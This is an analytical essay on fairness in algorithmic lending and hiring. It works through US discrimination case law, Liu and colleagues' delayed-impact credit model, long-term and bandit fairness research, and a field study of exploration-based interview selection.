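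Their objection is a good one when the score does predict performance. In the earlier example of 200 applicants, the employer hired six fewer successful recruits under equal selection rates. Kim's argument is strongest for changes that apply in the same way to everyone, such as removing a question unrelated to the job, and weakest for a model that adds points to one group's scores, which is close to what American law already forbids.

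### Steady shares and majority plaintiffs

An institution that keeps group shares steady from year to year may create evidence against itself. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that Black students made up between 10.0% and 11.7% of each class Harvard admitted from 2009 to 2018, and that other groups' shares were similarly steady. Harvard's admissions officers also compared the racial makeup of each class, as it took shape, with the previous year's, and could give more attention to a group whose numbers had dropped sharply. Roberts took the practice and the figures together as proof that Harvard was focused on racial numbers. The Court had long regarded racial balancing for its own sake as unconstitutional.

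Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the racial make-up of Harvard's applicants had also changed very little. A rough calculation supports her point. If a college admits 2,000 people a year and each has an 11% chance of being Black, the highest and lowest Black shares across ten classes will typically differ by about two percentage points by chance. Harvard's differed by 1.7 points, so a college that ignored race and chose from a stable pool could produce the same record. Roberts answered that Harvard needed racial preferences every year to keep its classes so even. The admissions officers' habit of checking and adjusting is better evidence for that than the steadiness of the shares.

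The case arose under the Equal Protection Clause and Title VI, which covers institutions that receive federal money, so it does not directly govern private employers. But they would be unwise to ignore it. An employer that boosts whichever group fell behind last month will equalize selection rates over time and leave a record much like Harvard's. A rejected white applicant could use that record to argue that race decided the outcome.

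*Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) made such claims easier to bring under Title VII. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, lost a promotion to a lesbian colleague and then lost her existing post to a gay man. The appeals court required majority-group plaintiffs to show "background circumstances" suggesting that their employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority, and it rejected her claim because she had not done so. The Supreme Court unanimously removed this extra requirement. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that Congress had given every individual the same protection, so courts could not ask more of some plaintiffs because of their group.

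Brennan had relied on the same word, "individual", in refusing to let Connecticut's promotion totals defeat Teal's claim. But *Ames* concerns only disparate treatment. A white candidate who failed Connecticut's test could now sue on equal terms if the state had rejected him because of his race. If he complained only that the test had nothing to do with the job, he would still have no disparate-impact claim, because white candidates passed it at a higher rate than Black candidates.

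## Lending over time: a model in which equal approval rates can help or harm

A borrower's credit score rises if she repays a loan and falls if she defaults, and the next lender sees the new score. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) modelled this feedback in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* for two groups of borrowers, one with lower scores than the other. They asked whether requiring equal selection rates or equal opportunity leaves the lower-scoring group better off than lending only to maximise profit. They found that under either standard the group's average score can rise, stay flat or fall. Much of the later research on fairness over time starts from their model.

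### When a loan raises a score

In the model, an applicant with score x has a chance ρ(x) of repaying. Repayment adds c₊ points to the score and default changes it by c₋, a negative number, so the average effect of a loan is

Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

Liu and colleagues set c₊ at 75 points and c₋ at −150. The average effect is then 225ρ(x) − 150, which is positive when the chance of repayment exceeds two-thirds. A borrower with a 90% chance gains 52.5 points on average, and one with a 60% chance loses 15.

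The lender makes a similar calculation in money. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, it profits only on borrowers whose chance of repaying exceeds 80%. If a default costs ten times as much, the chance must exceed about 91%. A borrower with a 70% chance would therefore gain from a loan on average, but either lender would lose money on it. Liu and colleagues assume that lenders generally need a higher chance of repayment to break even than borrowers do, because a default costs the lender the amount lent while repayment earns it only interest. Under that assumption, they prove that a lender that only maximises profit never lowers a group's average score.

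To find the effect on a whole group, they add up the effects at each score:

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

Here π(x) is the share of the group with score x and τ(x) is the share of those people who get a loan. Refused applicants add nothing to the sum, because the model leaves their scores unchanged.

### The outcome curve

Liu and colleagues plot Δμ against the group's approval rate and call the result the outcome curve. A lender approves applicants with the highest scores first, so the first loans raise Δμ the most. The curve rises until the next borrower's chance of repayment drops to two-thirds, then falls, and may end below zero.

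Suppose group B has 100 applicants, in five sets of 20 whose chances of repayment are 90%, 70%, 60%, 50% and 40%.

| Approval rate in group B | Chance of repayment among the last 20 approved | Average effect on those 20 | Change in group B's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| 40% | 70% | +7.5 | +12.0 |
| 60% | 60% | −15.0 | +9.0 |
| 80% | 50% | −37.5 | +1.5 |
| 100% | 40% | −60.0 | −10.5 |

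A profit-maximising lender that needs an 80% chance of repayment approves 20% of group B. Any rate between 20% and 50% would raise the group's average more. Between 50% and 82.5% the average still rises, but by less than it would at 20%, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. At 82.5% the average does not change. Above that it falls, which they call active harm.

Under equal selection rates, where group B ends up on this curve depends on the size of group A, because the lender chooses whichever common rate is most profitable. Suppose that 90% of group A have a 90% chance of repaying and the other 10% have a 40% chance. Without a fairness rule, the lender approves 90% of group A. If a repaid loan earns one unit, the lender loses half a unit on average by refusing someone with a 90% chance, and two units by lending to someone with a 40% chance. So if group A is more than four times the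 size of group B, the lender loses less by approving people in group B with a 40% chance than by refusing people in group A with a 90% chance.

| Size of group A relative to B | Equal selection rates: approval rate in B and change in its average score | Equal opportunity: approval rate in B and change in its average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 40%, +12.0 | 40%, +12.0 |
| 2.5 times | 60%, +9.0 | 60%, +9.0 |
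| 3.5 times | 80%, +1.5 | 60%, +9.0 |
| 5 times | 90%, −4.5 | 80%, +1.5 |

So requiring equal approval rates can leave the same people in group B better off than profit-maximising lending would, or it can lower the group's scores. The risk of harm is greater for small minorities, because the lender has more business with other borrowers to protect.

Equal opportunity is the more cautious standard in this example because it counts only people who would repay, but it can also lead to too little lending. Suppose 30 of group B's 100 applicants have a 95% chance of repaying and 70 have a 5% chance, while an equally large group A divides evenly between 90% and 70%. A profit-maximising lender approves 30% of group B and 50% of group A. That includes 89% of the people in group B who would repay, but only 56% of those in group A. The most profitable way to equalise these two shares is to cut group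 B's approval rate to 19%, which reduces the group's average gain from 19 points to 12. Liu and colleagues prove that equal selection rates never reduce lending to the disadvantaged group in this way, and they conclude that neither standard is better in general.

### The test on American credit scores

Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, comparing white and Black borrowers, weighted as 82% and 18% of the population. They counted a borrower as defaulting if she left a debt on any account unpaid for at least 90 days during the following 18 to 24 months.

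When a default cost the lender four times what it gained from a repaid loan, equal selection rates lowered Black borrowers' average score. Equal opportunity and profit-maximising lending had similar effects, and neither lowered the average. When a default cost ten times the gain, no rule lowered it. A lender facing such losses approves a smaller share of both groups when the rates must be equal. Without a fairness rule, it also refuses many people whom a loan would help, so a fairness rule can do more good.

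The scores and repayment rates in this test came from real records. The gain of 75 points, the loss of 150 and the lender's losses were assumptions, and nobody observed how any loan changed a borrower's score. The result shows that equal selection rates could do harm with realistic groups of borrowers, but it doesn't show that they have done so.

### Two borrowers with the same score

The profit-maximising lender treats applicants with the same score alike, whatever their group, but a lender following one of the group standards might not. Suppose group A is five times the size of group B, and one applicant from each group has a 40% chance of repaying. A lender that equalises selection rates gives the group B applicant a 50% chance of a loan and the group A applicant no chance. Under equal opportunity, the lender refuses both. But it approves every group B applicant with a 90% chance of repaying,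 and refuses about 9% of group A applicants with the same chance.

Treating the two applicants with 40% chances differently breaches individual fairness, but it is hard to say which of them is harmed. The applicant in group A gets no loan, while the one in group B, if approved, loses 60 points on average. Ben-David and colleagues warn that one cannot tell from a pair of cases which person was harmed. Their warning is especially relevant here because the "favourable" decision may be the harmful one.

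A single cutoff at a two-thirds chance of repayment would treat applicants with equal scores alike. It would approve 40% of group B, the rate that gives that group its largest average gain, and 90% of group A, so it would not equalise approval rates. The lender would make no profit on group B, instead of ten units. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar policy, in which the lender maximises the disadvantaged group's average gain while keeping its loss of profit within a limit. Their policy allows a lower cutoff for that group. They acknowledge that separate cutoffs may face legal challenges, and American credit law restricts lenders from favouring one class of borrower.

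Targeting the outcome directly requires good forecasts of how loans affect people. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) offers a learning algorithm that keeps the chance of returning a rule with an unfair long-term impact below a tolerance set by the user, such as 5%. According to the survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), such methods typically learn from past decisions and estimate delayed effects from the outcomes observed since. They therefore need the follow-up data that Liu and colleagues had to replace with assumed numbers.

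### How much depends on the assumptions

The size of the default penalty matters most. If a default lowered a borrower's score by 75 points instead of 150, a loan would help anyone with a better than even chance of repaying. With no change in the lender's behaviour, equal selection rates would raise group B's average by 19.5 points in the case where they had lowered it by 4.5. Profit-maximising lending would raise it by 12.

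The results also depend on what the model assumes about refused applicants. Liu and colleagues note that in reality a refusal may lower a score slightly, though by far less than a default, and they show how to include such effects. Suppose a refusal lowered scores by 15 points on average, perhaps because applicants turned to a worse lender. Anyone with more than a 60% chance of repaying would then be better off with a loan.

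The model also assumes that a given score implies the same chance of repayment in both groups. The 2003 records did not fit this assumption, so Liu and colleagues let that chance differ by race. They also note that the lender may be measuring one group's scores wrongly. If it underestimates a group, it lends that group too little under every rule, and fairness standards become more likely to help. Because repayment at the same score differed by race, two borrowers with equal scores may not be equal risks, so the raw score may be a poor measure of similarity for individual fairness.

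Averages also hide large individual gains and losses. When 80% of group B is approved, its average rises by 1.5 points, but for every 100 members, one would expect 54 to gain 75 points each and 26 to lose 150 each.

### More than one round

Liu and colleagues studied a single round of lending, partly because wider economic changes might outweigh the effects of selection over longer periods. D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues extended the problem to many rounds in 2020. In their simulation, described in *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020), a bank sees each applicant's score and group, sets cutoffs and makes loans. Each repayment or default changes the borrower's score, and the bank uses the results to choose its next cutoffs.

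They compared a profit-maximising bank with one that also had to satisfy equal opportunity. The second bank sometimes used a lower cutoff for the disadvantaged group, whose scores then fell further behind than under the first bank. Equal opportunity had not done this damage in Liu and colleagues' test on the 2003 scores. In the simulation, though, the group also received significantly more loans in total than under the first bank. Srinivasan leaves open which result matters more. People borrow to buy things they need, so a wider score gap alone does not show that the group was worse off. Despite the damage to its scores, the group was still ahead in total loans when the simulation ended.

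Equal opportunity in each round also failed to produce equal opportunity overall. Suppose that in the first year a bank approves 80% of the people in each group who would repay a loan, and in the second year it approves 40%. Group A has 100 such people in the first year and 50 in the second, while group B has 50 and then 100. Over the two years, the bank approves 67% of the people in group A who would repay and 53% of those in group B. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Because of it, a bank that passes an audit of each year can fail an audit of both years together.

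Other simulations get different results by changing how people respond to decisions. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (2020) also used American credit scores. Under one assumption about how decisions affect people's later ability to repay, equal selection rates generally led to a more equal long-run state than equal opportunity did. Under others, the share of people able to repay could keep rising and falling. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) returns to Liu and colleagues' scenario and warns that rules that are fair at each step can still widen the credit gap over time.

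In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025), a fairness-constrained model narrowed the gap in approval rates over repeated lending cycles, but the disadvantaged group's credit scores barely improved with or without the constraint. A model that left out group membership scored best on combined measures of profit and fairness, at every profit weighting from 30% to 90%. A lender can evidently narrow the gap in approvals without doing much to narrow the gap in scores.

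### When applicants leave

All these models keep the same people applying. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, let dissatisfied people leave. The number in a group changes from one round to the next according to

N(t+1) = r(t)N(t) + β

where r(t) is the share of the group that stays and β is the number of newcomers. If two groups each gain 100 newcomers a round, and one keeps 90% of its members while the other keeps 80%, they settle at 1,000 and 500 people. If the shares are 95% and 70%, they settle at 2,000 and 333.

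The shares can drift apart because the decision maker minimises its total errors. A larger group counts for more in that total, so the rule suits it better. If people leave when the rule serves them badly, the smaller group shrinks and counts for even less when the next rule is set. Zhang and colleagues prove that under certain conditions a group's share, once it starts to fall, keeps falling. This can happen whether the decision maker uses one cutoff for everyone, equal selection rates or equal opportunity.

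Zhang and colleagues propose equalising whatever makes people leave. If errors drive people away, the two groups should face the same error rate. In the experiments with artificial data, that standard kept the groups' shares steady, while the other standards let one group dominate, sometimes even when the other group had more newcomers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that loan applicants may leave because of refusals instead, in which case the remedy would be equal selection rates. But their experiments used artificial data and a dataset on personal incomes, not loans, so they do not establish why borrowers leave. Equalising error rates also has a drawback, because a lender can do it by making more mistakes about the larger group.

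*Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, by Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, applies the idea to simulated lending. Each applicant knows ten others, eight of them from the same group. An applicant able to repay leaves after two refusals in a row. Any refused applicant also leaves if she sees her own group refused more often than the other, or if the bank was right that she would default. Dankloff and colleagues tested the two group standards and a causal standard, under which an applicant's chance of approval at a later date must not depend on group membership.

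| Bank's rule | Applicants remaining in round 5 | Gap between groups' retention in round 2 | Gap in round 5 | Long-term unfairness in round 5 (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 15.0% | 26.6 points | 14.0 points | 0.244 |
| Equal selection rates | 18.0% | 9.4 points | 2.8 points | 0.610 |
| Equal opportunity | 22.4% | 4.2 points | 3.6 points | 0.329 |
| Causal standard | 24.2% | 0.8 points | 1.6 points | 0.053 |

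With no fairness rule, the protected group left much faster than the other group. The bank's measured unfairness was lower than in a simulation where nobody could leave, because many of the people it treated worst had left. With equal selection rates, the other group left faster. The causal standard did best on long-term unfairness, but Dankloff and colleagues took both the standard and that measure from the same earlier work, so the comparison favours it. The standard also produced small gaps in retention between the groups, which is more independent evidence for it. Each fairness rule reduced the accuracy of the bank's decisions by four to five percentage points in the final round.

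### Loans that nobody made

Real lenders see the defaults among people they approve, but they never learn which of the applicants they refused would have repaid. Most of these simulations avoid this problem.

A lender sees whether applicants repay only if it approves them, so some of its mistakes last longer than others. Suppose it lends only to applicants with at least an 80% chance of repaying. If it believes a group of applicants has an 85% chance when the truth is 75%, it lends to them, sees the defaults and corrects its estimate. If it believes 75% when the truth is 85%, it refuses them all and gets no repayment data to correct the estimate. The missing outcomes also make equal opportunity hard to check, since it depends on how many refused applicants would have repaid.

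Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, argue that this uncertainty falls unevenly, because lenders have less data on groups they used to exclude. They simulated loan applications so that they could know what refused applicants would have done. The lender started with complete outcomes for the first quarter of the simulation. From then on it learned only from the loans it made. Lee and colleagues compared five approaches, none of which included a fairness rule:

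- an ordinary model that never experiments;
- random loans to some applicants in an uncertain middle range;
- loans in that range weighted towards likelier repayers;
- random loans to applicants whose margin of error straddles the cutoff;
- a model that includes estimated results for refused applicants in its calculation of profit.

They also distorted the data, for example by making one group's repayment records or recorded incomes misleading. With moderate bias in the repayment data, the model that estimated refused applicants' results reduced the gaps between groups most, at little or no cost in profit according to the main text. In the wider set of experiments in the appendix, however, the same model was consistently the least profitable, and it ranked worst on fairness when recorded incomes were misleading. Weighted lending made the most profit in nearly every condition, but no method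 was best throughout.

As printed, the formula behind the results for refused applicants counts turning away a good borrower as a loss the size of a default, and avoiding a default as a gain the size of a repaid loan. A lender following it would approve anyone with a better than even chance of repaying, however expensive defaults were. The model is trained with a different formula, which credits the lender with expected profits from people it refuses. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that counting missed opportunities correctly would make lending fairer at no cost.

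Allowing for uncertainty can also lead a lender to treat two borrowers with the same estimated chance of repayment differently. Suppose the estimate is 75% for both, based on 1,000 similar past borrowers for one and 40 for the other, so the margins of error are about 3 and 13 percentage points. One rule that Lee and colleagues describe approves anyone whose estimate plus margin exceeds the cutoff. With a cutoff of 80%, it refuses the first borrower and approves the second. Lee and colleagues distinguish this from affirmative action because the rule depends on how much data is missing, not on group membership. But where a group's past exclusion caused the shortage of data, the rule will often favor the same applicants as affirmative action would.

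They also warn that lending at random may lead to different decisions for people with identical records, which could breach discrimination law. Dwork and colleagues' formula would allow such a lottery if similar applicants had similar odds, but a lender would still have to explain the refusal to an applicant who lost the draw.

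## Hiring while learning: algorithms that must try people out

An employer that has to learn from its own hiring faces a bandit problem. It hires someone, observes the result and hires again, but like a lender, it never learns how the people it rejected would have done. Computer scientists measure its performance by regret, which is how much worse it does than an employer that knew from the start whom to hire.

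Many algorithms keep regret low through optimism. They judge each kind of applicant by the top of the range that very probably contains its true success rate, as the lending rule did when it added the margin of error to the estimate. Suppose an employer estimates that 60% of economics graduates succeed, give or take 5 points, and 55% of philosophy graduates, give or take 15. The tops of the ranges are 65% and 70%, so the employer hires the philosopher. If philosophers do badly, their range soon drops and the employer stops hiring them, but the economist in this round has still lost the job to someone with a lower estimated chance of success.

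### A rule against favouring the worse candidate

Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, proposed a rule that forbids gambles of this kind. If π is a candidate's chance of selection and μ is the candidate's true expected performance, then for any two candidates i and j,

πᵢ > πⱼ only if μᵢ > μⱼ

The rule applies to every pair of candidates in every round, and the algorithm's chance of ever breaking it must be small, such as 5%. It is a version of individual fairness that measures similarity by expected performance. Dwork and colleagues assumed that somebody would supply the measure in advance, but here the algorithm has to learn it while making decisions. The rule does not require equal selection rates. A group that performs worse on average may get fewer jobs, but when its candidate is at least as good as the other group's, the algorithm may not favor the other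 candidate.

An employer that already knew every success rate could follow the rule by always hiring the best candidate. While it is still learning, though, it has to give equal chances to any two candidates whose ranges overlap, since either might be the better one. An example with three kinds of candidate shows how far this requirement can extend.

| Kind of candidate | Estimated success rate | Range |
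|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% to 90% |
| B | 65% | 55% to 75% |
| C | 50% | 40% to 60% |

The true rate could be 72% for both A and B, so the employer must give them equal chances. It could also be 58% for both B and C, so the employer must treat them equally too. A and C must then have equal chances, even though the employer is confident that A is better. Joseph and colleagues call this chaining. Each kind gets a one-third chance, and if the estimates are right, 65% of recruits succeed, compared with 80% if the employer hired only A.

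Joseph and colleagues' formula for the ranges is cautious because the ranges have to hold in every round at once. With a 5% tolerance for error, ranges this wide correspond to about 1,000 hires of each kind. The employer could have told A from C after about 410 hires of each, but the chain through B lasts until the employer has made about 1,900 hires of each kind, or 5,700 in total. It may hire A alone only after that, and by then it has lost about 860 successful recruits.

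Fairness slows learning more as the number of kinds, k, grows. An ordinary algorithm begins to do clearly better than random choice after a number of rounds proportional to k. The algorithm in *Fairness in Learning* needs a number proportional to k³, and Joseph and colleagues prove that no fair algorithm can improve on this in the worst case. Their proof uses kinds whose success rates are so close that telling neighbouring kinds apart takes about k² hires of each. Until the employer can tell them apart, all k kinds must share the hires equally, so learning takes about k³ hires in total. Going from 3 kinds to 30 would multiply an ordinary algorithm's learning time by about 10 and a fair one's by about 1,000.

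Real employers and lenders know more about each applicant than a category. How much fairness slows learning then depends on how the facts in an applicant's file relate to success. If each fact adds or subtracts a fixed amount, a fair algorithm can learn reasonably quickly. But suppose borrowers repay only if they have a degree, a clean driving record and no earlier default, and the lender does not know which facts matter. The learning time can then grow exponentially with the number of facts on file, because a fair algorithm may favour someone only when it is sure. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) later gave better performance guarantees with fewer assumptions about the available choices. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) still uses the same fairness rule, because an algorithm with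 low overall regret can repeatedly put the same choices at a disadvantage.

### When a hire changes the next round

In a bandit problem, today's choice affects what the employer knows but not who applies tomorrow. Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, drop that restriction. In one of their examples, a firm can keep hiring from a part of the applicant pool it understands well or try a wider range of people. Trying a wider range may lower productivity at first but lead to a stronger pool later. Judging each choice by its immediate reward would forbid accepting that early loss, so they define the better choice as the one with the higher long-term reward, with rewards in later years counting for less.

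With that change, the rule can make learning take far longer. A hiring example illustrates their proof. Each year, a firm recruits either from its usual universities or through a new apprenticeship scheme. The scheme benefits the firm, if at all, only after ten consecutive years, and a single year off sends the firm back to the start. If the scheme has no benefit, the two choices are equally good and the rule requires the firm to choose each with equal probability. The firm cannot exclude that possibility until it has completed the ten years, so it has to toss a coin every year. Getting ten apprenticeship years in a row would take 2,046 years on average, whereas without the rule the firm would know the answer in ten. In general, the time needed under the rule grows exponentially with the number of situations the firm can be in, while algorithms without the rule need only polynomial time.

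Jabbari and colleagues tried two ways of loosening the rule. The first let the algorithm favour a worse choice by a small margin of probability, but learning time still grew exponentially with the number of situations. The second barred the algorithm from favouring a choice only if that choice was substantially worse. Their algorithm's learning time then grew polynomially with the number of situations, though still exponentially with how far ahead the firm looks. A firm that values next year's results at 99% of this year's looks about ten times as far ahead as one that values them at 90%.

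These are worst cases, designed for a proof. A firm that sees the effects of its hiring within a year or two would lose much less by following the rule. Still, the result is striking because the rule is so weak. Jabbari and colleagues point out that an algorithm could choose group A whenever A is better, toss a coin whenever B is better, and never break the rule. But they apply it to every decision, including those made while learning, because exempting even a small fraction of decisions could allow discrimination against an equally small group of people.

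Group standards raise the same feedback problem. *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2021) adapts two of them, equal selection rates and equal opportunity, to decisions that change future conditions. It uses simulated loan applicants to show why an algorithm needs to account for those changes.

### Decisions as precedents

The rule of Joseph and colleagues compares only candidates who appear in the same round, so a person refused in June cannot use it to complain that a similar person was accepted in January. *Individual Fairness in Hindsight* (Gupta and Kamble, 2021) extends individual fairness across rounds, for decisions where everyone agrees on what is better for the person, such as a larger loan or a lower price. Its two definitions use x for the size of the decision on a scale from 0 to 1, d for the distance between two people, and L for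 the constant that sets how much difference in treatment a given distance allows.

- Fairness-across-time requires |xₜ − xₛ| ≤ L·d for any two rounds t and s. Similar people get similar decisions whenever they apply.
- Fairness-in-hindsight requires xₜ ≥ xₛ − L·d whenever round t comes after round s. Nobody does much worse than a similar person did earlier, but later applicants may do better.

Suppose a bank lends at most $10,000, L is 1, and the bank has lent somebody $6,000. A later applicant at a distance of 0.1 from that borrower must get between $5,000 and $7,000 under fairness-across-time, and at least $5,000 under fairness-in-hindsight. An identical applicant must get exactly $6,000 under fairness-across-time and at least $6,000 under fairness-in-hindsight.

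If the bank already knew which loans were profitable, neither definition would cost it more in the long run than individual fairness costs in a single round. The extra cost comes from having to learn this by lending. In Gupta and Kamble's example, a bank enters a new market without knowing whether younger or older borrowers default more often. Its first applicant is 18. Under fairness-across-time, it must lend every future 18-year-old the same amount it lends her. If it lends $6,000 and the best amount is $9,000, it gives up the profit on $3,000 with each of them. The total loss grows in proportion to the number of applicants, and Gupta and Kamble prove that this is unavoidable except in trivial cases.

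Fairness-in-hindsight lets the bank start with small loans. Gupta and Kamble's algorithm, Cautious Fair Exploration, lends everyone the same small amount until the repayments strongly favour one explanation of who defaults. It then raises the loans of good risks and keeps lending the original amount to bad ones. The starting amount is a compromise, because hardly anyone defaults on a tiny loan and the bank learns little from it, but a larger amount commits the bank to larger loans to bad risks from then on. If small loans are as informative as large ones, the bank's total loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of applicants. If the information shrinks in proportion to the loan, the loss grows a little faster than the square root of that number, so 100 times as many applicants cause somewhat more than ten times the loss. These results assume that the bank can list all the possible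 explanations beforehand and that one of them is right.

Gupta and Kamble compare fairness-in-hindsight to legal precedent, under which a ruling binds later judges but seldom reopens earlier cases. This can disadvantage early applicants. Someone who got $100 in the first month has no claim under this rule, even if an identical person gets $9,000 a year later. But Gupta and Kamble do not let the passage of time alone excuse worse treatment, because a lender could then approve someone from one group, later refuse a similar person from another group, and cite the later date as the reason. Since decisions can only become more generous, a bank could not cut its lending to a type of borrower after a recession, and an employer with 90 posts a year could not give every applicant at least last year's chances if twice as many people applied.

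In *Preventing Disparate Treatment in Sequential Decision Making* (2018), Heidari and Krause propose a compromise. They require similar treatment only among people who arrive within K decisions of each other, and they allow a small tolerance, γ, on top of the distance between them. This lets the algorithm correct early mistakes gradually. Suppose K is 10, γ is 0.1, all applicants are identical, and the algorithm gives the first one a score of 0 when the right score is 1. It may give the next ten a score of 0.1, the ten after that 0.2, and so on, reaching the right score after about 100 decisions. Heidari and Krause prove that the consistency requirement never delays learning by more than K/γ decisions, which is 100 here. The loss from this delay therefore does not keep growing, unlike the loss under fairness-across-time.

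They tested their method on crime figures for 1,994 American communities and on a dataset of personal incomes. Tightening the tolerance reduced accuracy faster than lengthening the span did, but the method's accuracy was still comparable to an unconstrained method's. The results are less informative about hiring, because the algorithm learned the right answer after every decision, while an employer doesn't find out how the people it rejects would have performed.

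Heidari and Krause modelled their definition on the usual way of proving disparate treatment, which is to point to a similarly situated person outside one's protected group whom the employer treated better. Like other versions of individual fairness, their definition covers more than the law does. But it is narrower in one respect, because two applicants can no longer be compared once K other people have come between them, and employment law sets no such limit.

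### A bonus for unfamiliar applicants

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested the optimistic approach on 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company from January 2016 to April 2019, for jobs in fields such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters interviewed about 5% of applicants, and the company hired about 10% of those.

Li and colleagues built two algorithms to choose whom to interview, and trained both on interviews from 2016 and 2017. The ordinary one ranks applicants by their estimated chance of getting the job if interviewed. The exploring one adds a bonus that is larger for applicants whose characteristics are rare in the training data. An applicant with an estimate of 30% and a bonus of 4 points would rank below one with an estimate of 25% and a bonus of 10. Both algorithms then selected from the 2018 and 2019 applications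 in batches of 100, updating after each batch and choosing as many people as the recruiters had.

The table below gives the racial makeup of each interview pool. The selection-rate column, calculated from those shares, compares the lowest group selection rate with the highest, counting Black and Hispanic applicants as one group.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | White | Asian | Lowest selection rate as a share of the highest | Estimated share hired |
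|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (All applicants) | 13.3% | 28.5% | 58.2% | | |
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 33.8% | 56.8% | 60% | 10% |
| Ordinary algorithm | 4.2% | 40.2% | 55.5% | 22% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% | 40% | 27% |
| Exploring algorithm without race, ethnicity or sex | 14.1% | 22.6% | 63.3% | 73% | slightly below 27% |
| Ordinary algorithm with quotas | 18.6% | 23.7% | 57.7% | 59% | about 10% |

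The exploring algorithm more than doubled the Black and Hispanic share of interviews, while the ordinary one cut it by more than half. Both chose more women than the recruiters did, 38% and 41% respectively, compared with 34%. A more diverse pool can still have unequal selection rates, and none of the five methods meets the four-fifths rule. Selection rates were lowest for Black and Hispanic applicants under the recruiters and the ordinary algorithm, for Asian applicants under the exploring algorithm, and for white applicants under its race-blind version.

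The figures for hiring are less certain than those for race, because Li and colleagues knew the outcome only for applicants whom the recruiters had interviewed. They dealt with this in three ways. First, they looked only at interviewed applicants and compared the half that the exploring algorithm ranked highest with the half that a model of the recruiters' preferences ranked highest. The company had hired 17% of those who were only in the algorithm's top half, and 6% of those who were only in the recruiter model's top half.

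The percentages in the table come from the second method, which uses the results of interviewed applicants to estimate how similar applicants who were not interviewed would have done. This works only if the recruiters knew nothing important that is missing from the data. Li and colleagues consider that plausible, because recruiters never met the applicants and saw little beyond what the data records. Applicants chosen by strict recruiters also did no better than those chosen by lenient ones.

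The third method uses the fact that the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random. Some people got an interview only because they drew a lenient recruiter. In that group, the company hired an estimated 8.5% of those with high scores from the exploring algorithm and 6.3% of those with low scores. The difference is in the direction expected if the scores predict hiring, but it is smaller than its margin of error.

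Li and colleagues' quota experiment is weak evidence against quotas in general. When they required the ordinary algorithm's choices to match the racial makeup of each batch of applicants, its estimated hiring rate fell from 32% to about 10%. They blame the rigid timetable, under which the algorithm had to choose about one Black or Hispanic applicant per batch, however many strong ones had applied. But Black and Hispanic applicants filled only 19% of the places. If the company had hired none of them and the others had done as well as before, the rate would still have been about 26%. Most of the drop must have another cause, such as the constraints on the remaining places or noise in the estimates.

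The study has other limits. It measures quality by whether someone was hired, so it inherits any bias of the managers who made the final decisions, and Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only 180 of the people hired. Nobody used the algorithms to choose real interviewees. Neither algorithm showed signs of learning over the 16 months, so the study is better evidence of whom an exploring algorithm picks than of whether exploring improves its later choices.

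Li and colleagues ran simulations to study how the algorithms learn. When they made Black applicants steadily stronger, until the company would have hired every one it interviewed, the exploring algorithm detected the change much sooner than the ordinary one. When they made minority applicants weaker, the exploring algorithm sharply reduced the number it chose. The bonus therefore gives people from an unfamiliar group a chance to prove themselves, but it doesn't guarantee the group a lasting share of interviews.

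### Whether the bonus is disparate treatment

In the main version of the exploring algorithm, race, ethnicity and sex affect both the estimate and the bonus. Asian applicants got smaller bonuses because most applicants were Asian, and attending a highly ranked university raised their estimates less than it raised other applicants'. An Asian applicant who was narrowly rejected might therefore have got an interview if they had had the same record but been of a different race.

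That is probably disparate treatment. The company could reply that it wanted information, not racial balance, and reserved no places for anyone. Li and colleagues count the absence of reserved places as an advantage over quotas, which often face legal challenges. But Title VII protects individuals, and the applicant's race lowered her score even if the company wanted to learn about other groups. Curiosity about unfamiliar applicants would not meet the strong-evidence standard from *Ricci* either. The bonus also resembles adding points to one group's test scores.

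A bonus that ignores race and sex is much easier to defend. Everyone with the same education and work history gets the same score, so changing only an applicant's race cannot change the result. Black and Hispanic applicants still received 14% of the interviews, slightly more than their share of applications. But the algorithm keeps information such as geography, which may be correlated with race, and a plaintiff could argue that the company adopted the whole method to reach a racial target. Scalia's objection to discrimination "one step up the chain" would matter to that argument. The plaintiff would have to prove the motive, which would be easier against a company that tried ten versions and kept the one with the best racial totals than against one that wanted to fill its vacancies.

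The race-blind version could also affect disparate-impact cases. White applicants could complain that their selection rate under it was only 73% of Asian applicants' rate, and the company would have to defend the bonus as a business necessity. Black and Hispanic applicants suing over the ordinary algorithm, which selected them at 22% of the white rate, could present the race-blind version as a less discriminatory alternative. The company would then have to argue that this version was an inadequate substitute because it produced about five fewer successful hires per 100 interviews.

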